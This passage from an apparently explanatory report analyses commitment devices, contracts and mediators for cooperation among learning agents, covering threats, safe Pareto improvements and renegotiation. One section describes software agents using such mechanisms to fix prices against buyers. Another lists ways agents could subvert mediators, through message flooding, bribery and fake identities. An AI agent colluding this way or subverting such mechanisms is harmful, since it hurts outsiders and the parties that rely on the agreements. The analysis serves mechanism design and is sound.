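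| Training steps | 1 million | About 1.3 million |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 64 units each | Two, with 8 units each |
| Learning rate of the policies | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Result | Full cooperation | Mutual defection |

Zhu and colleagues blame the contract space. They say that without a specific choice of contracts and hand-made rules, MOCA couldn't find a contract that both agents would accept.

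This is plausible, because the original contract space makes the search very easy. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, so half of possible contracts solve the dilemma. If a contract could instead transfer any amount between −2 and 2 in each of the four outcomes, only about one random contract in 48 would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and one in 192 would make cooperating better whatever the other agent did. If the transfer couldn't depend on the agents' actions at all, no contract would help and the agents would be right to defect. Zhu and colleagues' own method has a much smaller search in this game, with only four joint plans, one of which is mutual cooperation.

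The training settings could also be a cause. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 128. Christoffersen and colleagues had found that minibatches of that size made results much worse in most of their training, although they were large enough for one phase of MOCA.

A fair comparison would first reproduce the original result with the original contract and settings, then change one thing at a time. Both methods should get the same number of games and the same tuning effort. MOCA should be compared with the decentralized version of Zhu and colleagues' method, because the centralized version gives each agent access to the other's policy.

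To find out where MOCA fails, the researchers could also force a payment of 1.5 on the agents that ended up defecting. If the agents then cooperate, they know how to play under a good contract, and the problem lies in proposing or accepting one.

Until somebody runs these checks, it seems most likely that both results are right. MOCA works when a person supplies a suitable form of contract, but it can't be relied on to find one.

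### Threats and races to commit

Commitment devices work for threats as well as promises. Suppose A and B have to divide 10. Each makes a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. Without commitments, say they settle on 5 each.

Now A binds itself to demand 8 and shows B that it has done so. B can accept 2 or get nothing, so it accepts 2. If A hadn't bound itself, B could have ignored the demand, because A would rather take 5 than get nothing.

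B can do the same to A, so the choice of whether to lock in a demand becomes a game of its own:

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A locks in 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Locking in helps an agent only if the other agent sees it before locking in its own demand, so both have a reason to hurry. If both lock in before either can check on the other, both get 0. In the equilibrium where A and B behave alike, each locks in 60% of the time. They clash in 36% of games and average 3.2 each, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

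A designer can reduce the damage by limiting the demands agents may lock in. With a cap of 6, each agent locks in only 20% of the time and averages 4.8.

Making the clash less harmful can leave both agents worse off. Suppose a mediator gives each agent 1 instead of 0 when both have locked in 8. Locking in is now less risky, so each agent does it 75% of the time, and their average falls from 3.2 to 2.75. A good remedy has to improve outcomes without making agents more aggressive.

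### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents may reject a reasonable outcome offered in place of the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two people who can either play Chicken or receive $5 each. Whether they should take the money depends on how they would have played. If each expects to go straight while the other swerves, neither may want the $5.

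A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to act for them. The players jointly tell their representatives to ignore some actions and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

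Each player then has to verify what the other's representative values, which requires seeing how it makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose a method that needs less transparency. The players first commit to act in the real game according to the result of a copy of the game that has no consequences of its own. They then play the copy, for example by writing down their actions and revealing them at the same time. Anyone can check afterward whether they kept the commitment.

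Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In one example, two drivers play Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is always better. The agreement makes use of it anyway:

| Choices in the copy | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
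|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver dares in the copy, the second concedes in the real game and the first pays the second 3. If both dare in the copy, a lottery makes them both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is as tempting as before. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each still dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

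This depends on the drivers playing both versions in the same way, which learning agents may not do. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, agents stopped cooperating more often when the researchers merely multiplied all the rewards by a constant. The agreement also makes clashes less severe but does not prevent them.

Some games have no such improvement, even with payments. In three of the four outcomes of the game where A and B divide 10, they already receive the full 10 between them, so neither can gain without the other losing. Any change to the fourth outcome alone would alter the incentives.

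For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a bet to an outsider. A and B would bind themselves to collect the 10 even when both have locked in, and to hand all of it to the bet's holder. They still get 0 from a clash, so their incentives don't change. A buyer who expects a clash 36% of the time would pay up to 3.6 for the bet. This gives each agent 1.8 in advance and brings their average back to 5. But the buyer profits when the agents clash, so the scheme is safe only if the buyer can't influence them. The agents must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

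Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Payments made improvements more common and larger, but they also tended to make choosing between them harder, because the agents could then argue about who should pay whom. Improvements can also be difficult to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding one is NP-complete in their original version, meaning that no known method is fast for every large game. With payments, standard optimization software can find one quickly.

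*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar agreement into programs that read each other. If their normal choices would clash and both contain the necessary instructions, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

### When reading another agent helps and hurts

Access to another agent's program can help an agent decide whether to trust it, but it can also make the agent easier to threaten.

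A threat works only on an agent that knows about it. Suppose B's owner can program it to wreck A's crop, which is worth 8 to A, unless A hands over a tool that is worth 5 to A but only 2 to B. If A can't read the program, it keeps the tool, and B loses 1 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. If A always simulates B before deciding, the owner has a reason to include the threat, because A will give up the tool to save its crop. Handing over the tool lowers their combined payoff by 3. A would be better off if B's owner knew that A couldn't inspect B's program.

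Too little information can also cause a clash. Suppose A and B both claim something worth 10, and fighting over it lowers each one's payoff by 2. B is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A can't tell which, but can make B one offer.

A strong B expects 6 from a fight, and a weak B expects 0. If A offers 6, B always accepts and A keeps 4. If A offers almost nothing, a weak B accepts and A keeps nearly 10, while a strong B fights and A expects 0. The low offer gives A nearly 5 on average, which is more than 4, so A makes it and they fight half the time.

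A strong B could prove its strength, but A might also learn from the proof how to beat B. If B's chance of winning then fell to 60%, B could expect only 4 from a fight and A would offer only 4, so B says nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's work on conditional revelation addresses this problem. B's program could disclose the proof only to a program that has already committed to offering 7 in return. A strong B then gets 7 instead of 6, A averages 6.5 instead of 5, and they never fight.

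Conditional disclosure works only for information that B can prove, and only if each side can read and verify the other's program, which is difficult with neural networks. It also pressures agents to reveal what they would rather keep private, because A will treat silence as a sign of weakness.

### Reopening a contract after one side has paid

Most contracts leave something out, so agents sometimes need to change them. If B's job turns out to cost 12 instead of 4 and is still worth 10 to A, both gain if B pays A 11 to cancel it. But if agents can reopen a contract after A has worked, the hold-up problem can return.

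Suppose the contract says that B will harvest A's corn but doesn't say when, and corn harvested late is worthless. Once A has done its job, B can demand an extra fee for coming on time. If they split the 10 at stake evenly, A keeps 5. At γ = 0.9, this is worth 3.65 to A at the start, which is less than the 4 that its job costs. A therefore never starts, even though B would not have broken the contract.

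Renegotiation can also weaken a deposit. Suppose B loses its deposit if B refuses to work, nobody receives the money, and A can waive the penalty. Once B has refused, A gains nothing from the penalty, so B can pay A to waive it. If they split the saved deposit evenly, refusing costs B only half of it, and the smallest deposit that deters refusal is 8 instead of 4. Giving the forfeited deposit to A would solve this, because A would have no reason to settle for less, but A would again have a reason to make false complaints.

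Who may propose changes also matters. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that reward contracts still lead to the highest total reward if one agent can keep proposing new contracts during the game, as long as a contract in force never simply lapses. The guarantee can fail if a second agent may also propose contracts, as it can with contracts signed before play.

A designer can test for these problems by letting either agent propose new terms after A has worked, and then retraining the agents. If A becomes less willing to work, B has probably found a gap in the mechanism that lets it demand more from A.

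### Agreements at the expense of outsiders

So far, the total has included only the agents that could sign the agreement. Suppose A and B are the only sellers of a product that costs 4 to make. Ten buyers each want one. The first would pay at most 14, the second 13, and so on down to 5 for the tenth. Each seller charges either 9 or 6. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and if the prices are equal, the sellers share them.

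If both sellers charge 9, six people buy and each seller makes 15. If both charge 6, nine people buy and each seller makes 9. If one charges 6 while the other charges 9, the cheaper seller makes 18. The sellers are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and "cooperating" means fixing the price at 9.

| | Both charge 6 | Both charge 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 18 | 30 |
| Buyers' total gain | 36 | 15 |
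| Everyone's total | 54 | 45 |

A deposit, reward contract or mediator would support this agreement as readily as any other. The mechanism could also pass all six tests, since both sellers gain equally and neither breaks the agreement. A report that counted only the sellers' rewards would show that the mechanism had achieved the full gain from cooperation, even though it made the group as a whole worse off.

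Sun and colleagues cite evidence of collusive pricing in online marketplaces and at gas stations, and argue that regulation alone is too slow to keep up with software agents. The alliances in the Gifting game worked similarly, since two players that swapped chips left the third with nothing.

The designer should list everybody the agents' actions affect, including those who can't sign an agreement, and measure their outcomes with and without the mechanism. Whoever enforces agreements can also refuse to enforce certain terms, such as minimum prices. Refusing is much harder on a public blockchain, where a contract can run without anybody reviewing it.

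### Attacks on commitment devices

Blockchains remove the need for one trusted party to hold deposits or carry out agreements, but they create other ways to cheat. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent might flood the network so that a mediator doesn't receive the other agents' commitments. When A and B divide 10, an agent that delays the other's message could commit to its own demand first and take 8.

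Mediators can also take bribes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two cars at an intersection follow signals from a mediator. One car's payoff averages about 4.3 if the signals are honest, but is 7 whenever the mediator sends the signal that favors it most. Its owner could pay about 2 for that signal and still come out ahead. An honest mediator sends the same signal a third of the time, so seeing it once doesn't prove bribery. If a corrupt mediator sent it half the time, the other car's owner would need about 32 signals before the excess over a third reached twice its standard error.

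The joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues needs no mediator, but it works only if neither agent sees the other's number before choosing its own. On a public blockchain, the agent that submits second could read the first number and choose one that wins. To prevent this, both agents can submit encrypted numbers and reveal them later. An agent that sees it has lost might then refuse to reveal its number, so both agents also need to post deposits.

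Fake identities are another risk, because software agents can create them more easily than people can. If three agents are supposed to share a pot equally and one of them registers three accounts, it collects three-fifths of the pot instead of a third.

Many blockchain systems rely on penalties, which fail when a single breach is worth far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an incident from April 2023 in which someone exploited such a gap, causing a $20 million loss. A designer who relies on penalties should therefore keep the most an agent can gain from one breach below what the agent would lose.
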